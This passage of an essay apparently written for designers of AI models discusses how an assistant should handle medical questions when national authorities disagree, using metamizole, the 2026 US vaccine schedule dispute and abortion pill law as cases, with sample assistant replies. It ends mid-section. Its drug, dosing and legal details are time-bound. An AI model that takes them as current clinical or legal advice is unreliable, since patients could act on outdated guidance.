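Most patients with severe pain who stop metamizole will take another painkiller, which has its own risks. Ibuprofen and similar anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) can cause stomach bleeding, kidney damage and heart attacks. Opioids can cause dependence and dangerously slow breathing. Paracetamol is safer at normal doses but often too weak for severe pain, and an overdose can cause liver failure.

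Some of these drugs may also affect white blood cells. GMJ News' *Common Pain Relievers Linked to Rare Blood Cell Disorder in New Users* (2026) describes an observational study of neutropenia, a low neutrophil count that includes cases milder than agranulocytosis. The study found stronger signals for metamizole and NSAIDs than for paracetamol or COX-2 inhibitors, a newer type of anti-inflammatory drug. Because the study was observational, it cannot prove that the drugs caused the difference. It also does not compare their total risks.

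The case for metamizole is strongest for patients who cannot safely take the alternatives, such as someone with severe pain after surgery and a history of stomach bleeding. Several doctors' groups and other contributors made this argument to the EMA. Campaigners have long rejected it. BUKO Pharma-Campaign and HAI-Europe's *Dipyrone A Drug No one Needs* calls the drug "unacceptably dangerous" and sees no advantage over safer painkillers. This objection is stronger against taking metamizole for a mild headache than against keeping it available for the surgical patient. A regulator still has to consider both uses, because people take metamizole for milder pain and for longer than its authorisation allows.

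### British patients treated in Spain

In November 2026, hospital pharmacists from Gandía presented a study of agranulocytosis in 41 patients admitted to hospital in the Alicante area in 2016 and 2017. All had taken metamizole, which Spaniards usually know by the brand name Nolotil. Seven of the 26 British patients and two of the 11 Spanish patients died. *Un estudio identifica nueve muertes asociadas al Nolotil en dos años* (Sisó, 2026) traces the data to a 2019 internal report for the Valencian government.

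The pharmacists concluded that British patients had a much higher risk, even after accounting for how many people took the drug and how much they used. They also concluded that doctors should avoid giving it to British patients. *British patients up to 120 times more likely to suffer deadly reaction* (Pawlowski, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the difference. Pawlowski's newspaper, the Olive Press, has campaigned on the issue for years alongside an activist who has recorded more than 40 British and Irish deaths.

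Spain's medicines agency objects that the study was descriptive and cannot establish how often the reaction occurs (Martínez Lorenzo, 2026, *Un estudio donde se revelan nueve muertes por consumo de metamizol*). This is a serious objection to the figure of 120, because researchers need to know how many British people took metamizole to calculate a rate. If public records omit tourists or private prescriptions, researchers could count a patient as a case but not as a user, which would make the rate too high. Language could also explain some of the deaths, since a patient who cannot read the Spanish leaflet may seek help later.

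Genetic studies have not settled the question. The largest genome-wide study found no variant clearly linked to the reaction, and a study of immune genes in the same patients found no major risk variant. Smaller studies found possible links, but their results conflicted. The samples were so small that the studies could have missed a real effect. The EMA could neither confirm nor rule out ethnic differences.

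An assistant should therefore not tell a British patient that she is 120 times more likely to react to metamizole. If a doctor in Alicante offers her the drug, the assistant can say that researchers have reported many British cases, that nobody has established the size of the risk, and that it is reasonable to ask about alternatives. She loses little by asking for another painkiller if one would suit her.

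### What "not approved here" can mean

A drug can be unapproved for reasons other than danger, though people often read "not approved" as "found to be dangerous". The United States regulator withdrew metamizole because of its side effects, but in Finland the manufacturer gave up its authorisation. For other drugs, a company may never have applied, perhaps because it expected few sales. The late American approval of the antibiotic pivmecillinam, for example, was not evidence of danger.

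Official documents do not always make clear whether a country revoked metamizole's authorisation or never granted it. The EMA's assessment lists France, Norway, Denmark and Sweden as examples of both. An assistant that has only this document can say that Norway does not authorise the drug because of agranulocytosis, but it should not claim to know whether Norway ever did.

The assistant should state which situation applies and when the decision was made, or say that it couldn't find out. It should also distinguish a ban on sales from a ban on possession, because separate rules cover what a traveller may bring in.

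### Agreement on the warning signs

An assistant cannot decide whether to recommend metamizole by following international consensus. European countries are split 18 to 12 in favour of the drug, but adding the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom makes the split 18 to 16. Neither count provides much information about the patient who is asking.

But both sides agree that metamizole can cause agranulocytosis and that patients who develop it need urgent treatment. In every country, the assistant should therefore give the same warning signs: fever, chills, a sore throat, and painful sores in the mouth, nose or throat or around the genitals or anus. It should add that antibiotics can hide these symptoms. Anyone with these symptoms should stop the drug and get medical help immediately. They need a full blood count that measures each type of white cell, and should not take more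 metamizole while they wait for the result.

The assistant should also check for reasons not to take the drug. European rules exclude anyone who has had agranulocytosis from metamizole or a related drug, has bone marrow problems, or has a disease that affects how blood cells form or work.

### A prescription, a holiday and a border

Suppose a woman in Munich has a prescription for metamizole after an operation and reads online that America banned it. An assistant with an American default might tell her not to take it, and she might replace it with ibuprofen without knowing whether that is safer for her. Following her jurisdiction gives a better starting point, but she has asked about the ban, so the assistant should also explain it:

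> Metamizole is authorised in Germany for severe pain, including pain after surgery. The US withdrew it because in rare cases it can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. You shouldn't take it if you have a blood or bone marrow disease or have had this reaction before. You should call your doctor for an alternative. If you get a fever, chills, a sore throat or painful sores in your mouth, nose, or genital or anal area, you need to stop taking it and get medical help immediately, even if you finished the tablets a few days ago.

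If she had asked only how to take the tablets, she would still need the warning signs but not the list of countries that ban the drug.

An American who took Nolotil in Spain and now has a fever in Chicago needs different advice. It is no use telling him that the drug isn't approved in the United States, because he has already taken it. His doctor may not think of agranulocytosis, or even recognise the brand name. The assistant could reply:

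> Please go to an emergency department now and don't take any more Nolotil. Tell the staff that it contains metamizole, also called dipyrone, and when you last took it. It can cause a dangerous drop in white blood cells, so ask for a full blood count with a differential. The drug isn't sold in the US, so show them the box if you still have it.

If he feels well, he doesn't need a routine blood test. Reactions after stopping usually appear within 5 to 10 days, though some experts who advised the EMA said one to two weeks. He should not use the leftover tablets, and he should watch for symptoms for two weeks.

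Metamizole is sold under dozens of brand names, including Novalgin, Analgin, Algocalmin and Pyralgina, and some brands have different ingredients in different countries. So the assistant should ask for the active ingredient before it identifies the drug.

A man in Warsaw who buys Pyralgina without a prescription may want to take it on a trip to Stockholm. Polish rules let him buy it, but Swedish rules determine whether he can replace it there, so the assistant needs to consider both. It should tell him that Swedish pharmacies don't sell it and that he should check the import rules with Swedish customs or the medicines agency before he travels. It shouldn't assume that bringing the drug into Sweden is legal or that it is a crime. He could also ask a pharmacist in Warsaw for a painkiller sold in both countries. If he does take Pyralgina with him, he should keep it in its original box with the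 leaflet, know the warning signs, and not share it with anyone in Sweden.

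## The American childhood vaccine schedule: when a national authority departs from other experts

Unlike the regulators that disagree about metamizole, the US government changed its childhood vaccine policy outside its normal procedures. The health secretary replaced the expert panel, his department then shortened the schedule without consulting even the new panel, and a federal judge blocked both moves. An assistant that follows the official guidance in the user's jurisdiction must first establish what that guidance is, and then whether it deserves the usual deference.

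### How the recommendations changed

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes the childhood schedule. It normally acts on the advice of outside experts on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The government's lawyers, Woodward and Zorn (2026), explain in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that the committee's votes take effect only when the CDC's director adopts them. The schedule is advice, but it affects insurance coverage, and states consult it when deciding which vaccines to require for school.

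In mid-2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of ACIP and chose replacements. That September the new panel advised against a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four and postponed a vote on hepatitis B, according to *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* (Lee, 2025). In December it voted to end the long-standing recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine. Parents and doctors would instead decide whether to vaccinate newborns whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) describes this change as central to the later court case.

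On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11. The six it removed were against hepatitis A, hepatitis B, rotavirus, influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). It now advised them only for children at high risk, or after parents had discussed them with a clinician, a process American officials call shared clinical decision-making. The CDC did not consult ACIP, as the Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* notes.

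The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body for children's doctors, had sued in July 2025 over changes to COVID-19 recommendations. In January, the AAP and other medical groups added the new schedule to their case, according to CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy’s changes to childhood vaccine policy*. On 16 March, Judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts, set aside the new panel's votes and stopped 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving.

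Murphy ruled on procedure. He found that Kennedy had not chosen the balanced panel that federal law requires, and he called the decision to bypass ACIP "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise embodied by that committee" (quoted by YubaNet). The order is preliminary, and a trial could still end differently. The ruling does not show that 17 vaccines are medically better than 11, so an assistant should not cite it as evidence about any vaccine.

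President Trump then supported the shorter list in two executive orders, the second dated 10 August. That order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026), also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once manufacturers sell them in the United States, and advises states to reconsider their school requirements. But an executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot itself change the schedule, as the law professor Dorit Reiss explains in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026).

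### What is in force

The older schedule still stands. Mosbergen reported in August that it was the same as in July 2025. An appeals court heard the case on 6 October, but the administration had appealed only the block on the 13 appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Winning that appeal would not by itself bring back the January cuts, though it could allow a new panel to vote for them. An assistant answering in December 2026 should therefore start from the older schedule and check for a newer ruling.

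| | Federal schedule in force | President's August order | American Academy of Pediatrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Every baby, from birth | High-risk groups, or shared decision | Every baby, from birth |
| Rotavirus | Every infant | Shared decision | Every infant |
| Influenza | Every child from 6 months | Shared decision | Every child from 6 months |
| COVID-19, healthy children | Shared decision | Shared decision | Every child aged 6 to 23 months |
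| Measles, mumps, rubella | Combined shot | Separate shots, once available | Combined shot |

On most vaccines, the law is currently consistent with paediatricians' advice. Published totals are less helpful because they differ, partly over whether to include COVID-19. Mosbergen counts 16 diseases on the federal schedule, others count 17 vaccines before the January cuts, and the AAP counts 18 diseases on its own schedule. The assistant should name the vaccines a child needs and leave out the totals.

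In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance to issue their own joint vaccine recommendations, and a group of northeastern states began similar work. A parent in Seattle may now get vaccine advice from the state, the CDC, the President and a paediatrician. Her child's school will follow the state's rules even if the President advises something different.

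Meanwhile, the federal process has stalled. ACIP has not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings by October. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) describes a new flu vaccine that has FDA approval and did well in older adults but has no CDC recommendation. If a patient asks about a vaccine like this, the assistant shouldn't present the missing recommendation as advice against it.

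This makes a model's training data a poor guide to the current schedule. A model trained on text from February 2026 would have learned a schedule that a court blocked in March, and many pages describing that schedule are still online. Retrieval helps only if the assistant checks that a document is both official and still in force.

### The argument from other countries

The administration mainly argues that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any comparable country, and more than twice as many doses as some European countries. Denmark, which has one of the shortest schedules in Europe, became the usual example. The White House adds that most of these countries keep vaccination rates high through trust and education rather than school mandates, and that parents should have as much choice as possible. In its August order, the administration promises to preserve access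 to the vaccines it no longer recommends for everyone.

These are legitimate considerations. Other rich countries do manage with fewer vaccines, and a panel may reasonably ask whether each dose is worth giving. But the health department built its list around vaccines that *all* the peer countries recommend. A vaccine fails that test if nine countries recommend it and a tenth does not, so adding more countries can only shorten the list. The department did not apply the test strictly, since it kept the chickenpox vaccine, which Denmark's programme has not included.

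A developer who tells an assistant to follow international consensus could make the same mistake. The WHO recommends a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby in every country, but keeping only what national schedules share would drop that recommendation, because some countries don't give the dose to every baby.

Danish experts have rejected the comparison too. Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr. Panel Picks* quotes Anders Hviid of the Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's public health institute, as saying that "public health is not one size fits all". Another Danish official, paraphrased by the strongly critical blog Techdirt, pointed to Denmark's free healthcare, high trust in government and lower rates of serious illness from the diseases it does not vaccinate against. AAP president Andrew Racine said in August that no new evidence justified major changes,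 and that the order was dangerous with American measles cases at a 35-year high.

A sound comparison would involve checking each foreign judgement against local facts, as the Tunisian panel did with European breast screening advice. For hepatitis B, the important facts are how many mothers carry the virus, how many of those mothers are diagnosed, and how reliably their babies receive care.

### The hepatitis B birth dose

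Hepatitis B is a virus that infects the liver. A mother who carries it can pass it to her baby during birth, often without knowing she has it. Most healthy adults clear the virus, but about nine in ten babies infected at birth develop a lifelong infection, which can lead to cirrhosis or liver cancer. A vaccine given within hours of birth can still prevent the infection, and babies of mothers known to be infected also receive an injection of antibodies.

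The United States has recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants since 1991, and reported new infections among children and teenagers have since fallen by about 99 per cent. That figure reflects the whole programme, including later doses and catch-up campaigns, so it does not measure what the birth dose adds. Denmark tests pregnant women and vaccinates the newborns of those who carry the virus. England's policy is between the two. It gives a birth dose to the babies of infected mothers and vaccinates all other babies from eight weeks.

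Well under 1 per cent of adults carry the virus in either Denmark or the United States, so infection rates alone cannot decide between these policies. A selective programme misses a baby when nobody tests the mother, or when somebody tests her but the baby does not receive the vaccine in time:

babies missed = births × share of mothers infected × (1 − share tested × share of identified babies treated in time)

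Two hypothetical countries each have 100,000 births, and 0.4 per cent of the mothers carry the virus, so each country has 400 babies at risk. The first has free antenatal care and a national patient register. It tests 99 per cent of mothers and treats 98 per cent of the babies it identifies, leaving 12 at-risk babies untreated. The second tests 85 per cent and treats 90 per cent of the babies it identifies, leaving 94 untreated.

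Not all the missed babies would become infected, because the risk depends on how much virus the mother carries. But the second country leaves nearly eight times as many exposed, even though the same share of mothers is infected. If both countries offered the vaccine to all newborns, the first would give about 8,400 extra birth doses for each missed baby it reached, and the second about 1,100. The second therefore has a much better reason to vaccinate everyone, and the first could reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

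Denmark resembles the first country. In the United States, more women receive little antenatal care, and more families change insurer or doctor, which makes it harder to trace a baby after the mother tests positive. Follow-up also takes months, because the baby needs further doses and then a blood test to confirm that they worked. A universal birth dose guards against failures at any of these stages. It also protects babies who might catch the virus from another relative, a risk that testing the mother cannot detect.

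There is a reasonable argument for delaying the first dose. A baby whose mother has a recent, reliable negative test and whose household has no infection faces a very small risk in the first two months, so a delay would probably make little difference to that child. Across millions of births, however, some test results will be missing, old or wrong, and some babies who leave hospital without the first dose will not return on time for the next appointment. Danish practice might suit the United States too, but officials would first need to ensure that hospitals test every mother and reliably trace every exposed baby.

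### National variation or a failure of process

The differences between Denmark's schedule and the old American one are ordinary variation. Each country's experts chose a policy that fits its health system, and an assistant can give Danish parents the Danish advice without a warning. The January 2026 American schedule is different because officials adopted conclusions reached elsewhere without the usual expert review of whether they suited American conditions.

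The usual reason for deferring to a national authority is that qualified people have weighed the evidence and local conditions. If a broken procedure means they haven't, the recommendation may still be right, but the assistant has to rely more on other bodies that have.

The government says Judge Murphy should not have intervened. At the October hearing, its lawyer argued that the order had stopped ACIP from working at all, since any new appointees might also be blocked. The chief judge of the appeals court questioned whether Murphy had explained his legal basis for barring the 13 members. If the court sides with the government, a new panel could meet, review the evidence and lawfully adopt a shorter schedule. The objection to the procedure would then be much weaker, though the medical objection would remain unless the panel had answered it.

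### A chatbot limited to official sources

The White House launched America.gov, a chatbot for questions about government services and health, in September 2026. It is billed as drawing its answers only from official government sources. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, a CBS News report, the physician Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. Some of its answers were right and others were wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

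Restricting a chatbot to official sources is sensible for many questions, such as how to enrol in an insurance programme, but it does not work for childhood vaccines because the official sources conflict. The President's August order and the federal schedule are both official, but only one recommends hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The chatbot still needs a rule for choosing between them, and the two documents alone do not show that a court blocked the January cuts.

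An agency can also change its account of the evidence. In November 2025 the CDC revised its web page on autism to say that studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. Large studies in several countries have found no link. An assistant that could use only American government pages could not check the revision against independent evidence, and its citations would make its answer look well supported.

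On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He suggested that it might contradict officials who overstate what vaccines do. By that reasoning, AI should also be free to contradict his own department, but a tool limited to government sources can't easily do that.

### Paracetamol, pregnancy and autism

Paracetamol (acetaminophen, sold in the United States as Tylenol) is another case. In September 2025 Trump and Kennedy linked its use during pregnancy to autism, and Trump urged pregnant women to avoid it. The FDA began changing the drug's label, but it was more cautious than Trump in its letter to doctors. It wrote that some studies had found an association and others had not, and that nobody had established that the drug causes autism.

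The EMA replied within a day that its advice had not changed and that pregnant women can take paracetamol when they need it, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. The British regulator also said there was no evidence that the drug causes autism in children.

The studies are hard to interpret because women take paracetamol for fevers, infections and pain, which may themselves affect the baby, and because families share genes. A large Swedish study dealt with part of this problem by comparing siblings whose mother had used the drug in one pregnancy but not in another, and the apparent link with autism disappeared. This is good evidence against a substantial effect, though sibling comparisons can miss a small one when mothers misremember what they took.

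In this case, an assistant that followed "the American position" would have had to choose between a speech and a regulator's letter issued on the same day, and the letter is the better source. Reporting only the speech could also do harm, because an untreated high fever is a risk in pregnancy, and ibuprofen and similar drugs are unsuitable for much of the pregnancy. A pregnant woman in Texas with a fever needs to know that paracetamol is still the usual choice, what dose is safe and when to call her doctor. If she asks about autism, the assistant can add that US officials have raised a possible link, that the better studies have not confirmed it, and that European and British regulators have not changed their advice.

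### When to depart from official advice

An assistant that follows the guidance of the user's jurisdiction can give workable answers on vaccines today, mainly because a court restored the earlier schedule. Between 5 January and 16 March 2026, it would have told parents that hepatitis B vaccine was no longer routine for newborns. A baby born in February to an infected but untested mother could have missed the dose as a result and caught an infection that no later correction would undo.

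But a rule that lets the assistant overrule an authority whenever it disagrees would be worse. Professional societies also make mistakes and have their own interests. The assistant can be confident and wrong about the evidence, and a persistent user might talk it into a different view. Unpopular official advice, including advice to intervene less, is sometimes right.

The assistant should therefore always report the official position, and give other advice equal prominence only when there is strong evidence against the official one. A developer could look at whether the authority followed its own procedures, whether it cited new evidence, and whether bodies that reviewed the evidence separately reached a different conclusion. The developer should also consider who would be harmed, and how badly, if the official advice were wrong. The January schedule gives cause for concern on all of these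 points. The American dispute over mammograms does not, because both sides published reasoned positions.

The developer should make this decision in advance, with outside clinicians and public health specialists, and publish it with a date and reasons. If the model decided during each conversation, different parents would get different answers, and nobody would be accountable for them. Companies are also open to pressure, because governments regulate them and buy their products. Publishing the tests makes it easier to see whether a company applies them equally to the American, Danish and Chinese governments, and to American administrations of either party.

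To report the dispute fairly, the assistant should mainly separate three things: what the official advice is and whether it is in force, who disagrees with it, and how strong the evidence is. It does not need to discuss Kennedy's motives or describe anyone as pro- or anti-vaccine. It should not give each side equal space, because that would suggest that the evidence for each is equally strong.

Most parents need very little of this. If a mother in Ohio asks which vaccines her newborn should have, the assistant can tell her that federal and paediatric advice both recommend hepatitis B vaccine at birth. If she says she read that the government had dropped it, a fuller answer helps:

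> It's still recommended for every newborn in the US. A federal panel voted in December 2025 to leave the choice to parents if the mother had tested negative, but a court set that vote aside. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends the birth dose too. If your test was negative, your baby's risk is low, but the dose protects against a missed infection or one caught from someone else. If you tested positive or haven't been tested, it's important to tell the hospital now, because your baby needs the vaccine within 12 hours of birth.

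A mother in Copenhagen who tested negative for hepatitis B should get a different answer. Denmark does not routinely offer her baby the dose, and she need not worry about that. If the family plans to move to Ohio, or a relative at home carries the virus, the assistant should suggest she ask her doctor about vaccinating the baby.

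## Abortion pills: when the law differs as well as the medicine

People can go to prison over abortion pills, whereas parents and doctors who depart from vaccine schedules rarely risk prosecution, because the schedules are mostly advice. An English clinic can post the two abortion drugs to a patient's home, but a doctor who posts the same drugs to Louisiana commits a crime under that state's law. An assistant that gets the law wrong can endanger people other than the user, such as a friend who picks up the parcel.

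Suppose a woman who is eight weeks pregnant asks an assistant whether she can take abortion pills.

### Similar medical limits

The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy* explains that mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. One or two days after taking mifepristone, the woman takes misoprostol, which makes the womb contract and expel the pregnancy. Doctors date a pregnancy from the first day of the last period, so at eight weeks she is on day 56 and probably conceived about six weeks ago.

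| | Limit for pills at home | Who is involved | Visit in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO guideline | Under 12 weeks | The woman can manage the process herself, with health workers available | Not required |
| US label and dispensing rules | 70 days (10 weeks) | A certified prescriber, and often a certified pharmacy | Not required since January 2023 |
| England | 10 weeks | Two doctors approve the abortion and a clinic supplies the pills | Not required, permanently since 2022 |

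At eight weeks, she is within all three limits. American doctors also prescribe the pills past the label's limit, through 77 days, according to Pharmacy Times (2026). In England the 10-week limit applies to taking the pills at home, and clinics can provide abortions later.

The WHO gives the patient the most independence, although some of its evidence is weak. WHO's *Recommendations and best practice statements across the continuum of abortion care* divides self-management into three tasks. The evidence for the first, judging whether the pills are suitable, is of low certainty. The evidence for the second, taking them without direct supervision, is of moderate certainty on effectiveness and low certainty on safety. There is high-certainty evidence that women do as well as health workers only for the third task, checking that the abortion is complete.

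The WHO recommends all three, partly because self-management is feasible and acceptable to women. Under GRADE, low-certainty evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, so another panel could reasonably have been more cautious. The WHO itself was more cautious in 2015, when it accepted self-assessment of eligibility only in research.

Its recommendation also requires that women have accurate information, good-quality drugs, support from trained health workers and access to a health facility. An assistant can provide only the information. WHO's *Abortion care guideline, 2nd ed* (2024) strongly recommends telemedicine for abortion, but its evidence review excluded apps that only give information, so the guideline doesn't show that a chatbot can replace the clinician.

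### Whom the law punishes

In England, two doctors must agree that a woman has grounds for an abortion under the Abortion Act 1967. The grounds include risks to her mental health, and in practice she can usually get an abortion at eight weeks. Since 29 April 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has exempted women from abortion offences relating to their own pregnancies, at any stage. EMJ's *Women Can No Longer Be Prosecuted for Abortion in England and Wales* (2026) notes that the 2026 Act did not change when or how professionals may provide abortions. Other people can still be prosecuted for giving or supplying the drugs outside the 1967 Act.

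The change covers only England and Wales. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that abortion outside the legal rules is still a common-law crime in Scotland, but that Northern Ireland decriminalised it in reforms between 2019 and 2022. An answer about criminal law that refers only to "the UK" is therefore too vague.

Since 27 January 2021, Poland has allowed abortion only when the pregnancy threatens the woman's life or health or results from a crime such as rape. Article 152 of its criminal code does not punish the woman, but anyone who performs an unlawful abortion with her consent, helps her have one or persuades her to have one faces up to three years in prison. In March 2023 a Warsaw court convicted an activist who had sent abortion pills to another woman. An appeal court overturned the verdict in February 2025 and ordered a new trial.

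Texas has banned almost all abortions since 25 August 2022, with an exception for medical emergencies. Anyone who provides an illegal abortion can face life in prison. The ban exempts the pregnant woman. A law from September 2021 also lets private citizens sue anyone who aids an abortion after about six weeks. House Bill 7, in force since 4 December 2025, allows lawsuits for at least $100,000 against people who make abortion pills in Texas, or who mail, prescribe or provide them to or from the state.

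Louisiana's ban also dates from 2022, and providers who break it face up to 10 years in prison. Since 1 October 2024 the state has classed both drugs as controlled substances. Possessing them without a valid prescription is punishable by up to five years in prison, though a pregnant woman who has them for her own use is exempt.

| | The woman | Prescriber or supplier | Friend or relative |
|---|---|---|---|
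| England, since April 2026 | No offence | Prosecution if outside the Abortion Act | Prosecution for supplying pills outside the Act |
| Poland, since January 2021 | No offence | Up to 3 years in prison | Up to 3 years for helping or persuading |
| Texas, since December 2025 | Exempt from the ban | Up to life in prison, and lawsuits | Lawsuits for aiding; prosecution possible for supplying |
| Louisiana, since October 2024 | Exempt from the ban and the possession rule | Up to 10 years in prison | Up to 5 years for holding the pills |

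An exemption does not guarantee that police will leave her alone. In April 2022 a Texas sheriff's office arrested a woman for murder over a self-induced abortion, and the prosecutor dropped the case within days because the law did not support it. An assistant should tell her that the ban exempts her from punishment, but should not promise that nobody will investigate.

### Pills sent from states with shield laws

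Much of the American conflict is now about doctors who prescribe abortion pills by telehealth to women in states with bans. Some states protect these doctors through shield laws. Justice Alito's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Louisiana* (2026) describes New York's law, which bars officials from cooperating with another state's case against a prescriber and lets the prescriber's name stay off the label. Alito considers this a scheme to undermine each state's right to regulate abortion. He cites one count of nearly 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana, more than before its ban.

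Shield laws protect the doctor but not people in the patient's own state. In January 2025 a Louisiana grand jury indicted a New York doctor and the mother of the teenager who had received the pills. New York's governor refused to extradite the doctor, but the mother lived in Louisiana and had no such protection. If an assistant told a user in Baton Rouge only that "shield laws protect telehealth", its answer would be dangerously incomplete.

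Federal rules allow certified pharmacies to mail mifepristone. Louisiana sued the FDA to bring back in-person dispensing, and a district judge put the case on hold in April 2026 while the agency reviewed the drug's safety. On 1 May the Fifth Circuit appeals court suspended the rules that allow mailing, but on 14 May the Supreme Court blocked that suspension during the appeal. At a hearing in September, appeals judges questioned whether Louisiana had the right to sue. Their ruling would not immediately change access, because the Supreme Court's order stays in place until the case returns to that court (Perrone, 2026, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year*).

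The FDA's review could change the rules sooner. The FDA's *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026), dated 7 October, says the agency is comparing about 100,000 women who used mifepristone with a similar number in another group. The agency expects results by mid-December and a report by March 2027, after which it will decide whether to change the restrictions. Its partners hold the medical data it is using, and these data may include few women who paid an out-of-state telehealth service themselves. Courts in Hawaii and Virginia have separately ordered the FDA to reconsider the 2023 rules, in cases brought by providers who find them too strict.

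As of early October 2026, mailing the pills to Louisiana complied with the FDA's rules but broke state law. Justice Thomas argued in his dissent that it also breaks the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century federal ban on mailing drugs for abortion. The Justice Department concluded in December 2022 that the Act does not prohibit mailing the pills if the sender does not intend anyone to use them illegally. An assistant can report both readings, but it should not present a dissent as the court's ruling.

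### Four things an assistant might do

An assistant asked about abortion pills might do several things that carry different legal risks. It might state the law or medical facts, such as how the drugs work and when bleeding is dangerous. It might recommend what the woman should do, for example take the pills or continue the pregnancy. It might also help her get the pills by choosing a supplier, filling in the form or, if it can make purchases, placing the order.

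None of the abortion bans described here prohibits sharing general medical facts or an accurate account of the law, but some legislators have tried to restrict information about how to get an abortion. A 2022 South Carolina bill would have made it a crime to run a website that tells the state's residents how to get an abortion, if the operator knew they would probably use the information to get one. A Texas bill, SB 2880, would have covered people who gave information on obtaining the pills and websites that helped someone get them. It passed the state senate in 2025 but not the house. Texas instead adopted House Bill 7, which covers the drugs themselves and exempts speech that the US Constitution protects.

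The Comstock Act is an exception at the federal level, because its text also covers information on where to get abortion drugs. Congress extended it to online services in 1996, but the Justice Department said then that it would not enforce the ban on abortion speech, which it considered unconstitutional. A future administration could take a different view, though it would have to defend that view in court.

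Recommending an abortion is riskier, most clearly in Poland, where persuading a woman to have an unlawful one is a crime. It is also unclear how much information counts as help under Polish law. Article 152 doesn't define "help", but under the penal code's general rules on accomplices it includes giving advice or information. Helping someone obtain the drugs carries the greatest risk in Poland, Texas and Louisiana. In England it is lawful to direct a woman to an approved clinic.

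These laws apply to people and companies, not to software, so any case would be against the developer or its staff. Prosecutors would usually have to prove knowledge or intent, which is difficult when nobody at the company has read the model's answer. American websites have broad immunity for what their users post, but that immunity may not cover text from a company's own model. In England, the 2026 Act lets ministers extend online safety duties on illegal content to AI services. The provision doesn't mention abortion and creates no duties until ministers make regulations.

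### Compliance, information and objections to abortion

One argument for strict compliance with local law is that abortion involves a moral disagreement medical evidence can't resolve, and many people think voters and their representatives should settle it. A California company that helps people avoid Louisiana's law overrides that decision without being accountable to anyone there. Compliance can also protect users and their families from prosecution.

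But strict compliance requires companies to withhold less than cautious ones may assume. A developer who blocks every answer about mifepristone in Texas goes further than Texas law requires, and would also deny answers to a woman whose doctor has prescribed it for a miscarriage. If a law did require the assistant to leave something out, it could at least tell the user that something was missing, as OpenAI has promised to do.

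Those who think an assistant should give full medical information in every country argue that women will take these pills whether or not it discusses them, and that taking them without information is more dangerous. The WHO says in its guideline that states must make accurate, evidence-based abortion information available confidentially. The case for giving information is strongest for warning signs and the limits on safe use. It is weaker for help with ordering the drugs, because that goes beyond information and can expose other people to prosecution.

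Information about the drugs can also help someone harm a pregnant woman. Louisiana's 2024 law followed a case in which a man in Texas secretly gave his pregnant wife misoprostol. An assistant should refuse to help anyone give the drugs to a woman without her knowledge, whatever the local law.

People who object to abortion itself believe that it kills a human being with a right to life. In their view, the procedure's safety for the woman does not justify it, and an assistant that finds a supplier takes part in a grave wrong. Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, says the WHO's clinical handbook shows doctors how to violate "the preborn's human rights". C-Fam's *WHO Advises Telemedicine Abortions/Eliminate Conscience Protections for Doctors* argues that the WHO has moved away from international consensus. C-Fam has a point, because the WHO's clinical advice does not represent agreement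 on the law. The FDA reports that about 100 countries have approved mifepristone, but a country can approve the drug and still tightly restrict abortion.

Opponents also raise practical concerns that evidence can test. Right to Life UK warns that remote consultations can miss coercion, wrongly dated pregnancies and health risks, in a statement reproduced in ObiterJ's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists considers the service safe and effective. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted 191 to 119 against a return to mandatory in-person appointments, according to *Decriminalisation of abortion* (2026), by the anti-abortion group SPUC. Even under the current rules, an assistant can address these concerns by telling women to mention any uncertainty about their dates and by asking whether anyone is pressuring them.

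A workable policy is to give medical facts and the current law everywhere, leave the decision about the pregnancy to the woman, and limit practical help to care that is lawful where she will receive it. This would be hardest on a woman in Texas who cannot travel, since she would get information but no help ordering pills. Someone who is opposed to all abortion would still object to the help offered in England. The assistant should be equally willing to help a woman find antenatal care, financial support or information on adoption.

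### The same question in four places

In England, the assistant can answer the eight-week question simply:

> Yes, pills are usually an option at eight weeks. You can contact an abortion service directly for a free NHS consultation by phone or online. If the pills are suitable, the clinic can post them to you. You can only take them at home before 10 weeks, so it's best to get in touch this week. The clinic will need to know if you're unsure of your dates, have a coil in place or have pain on one side.

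In Poland, the law has to come first:

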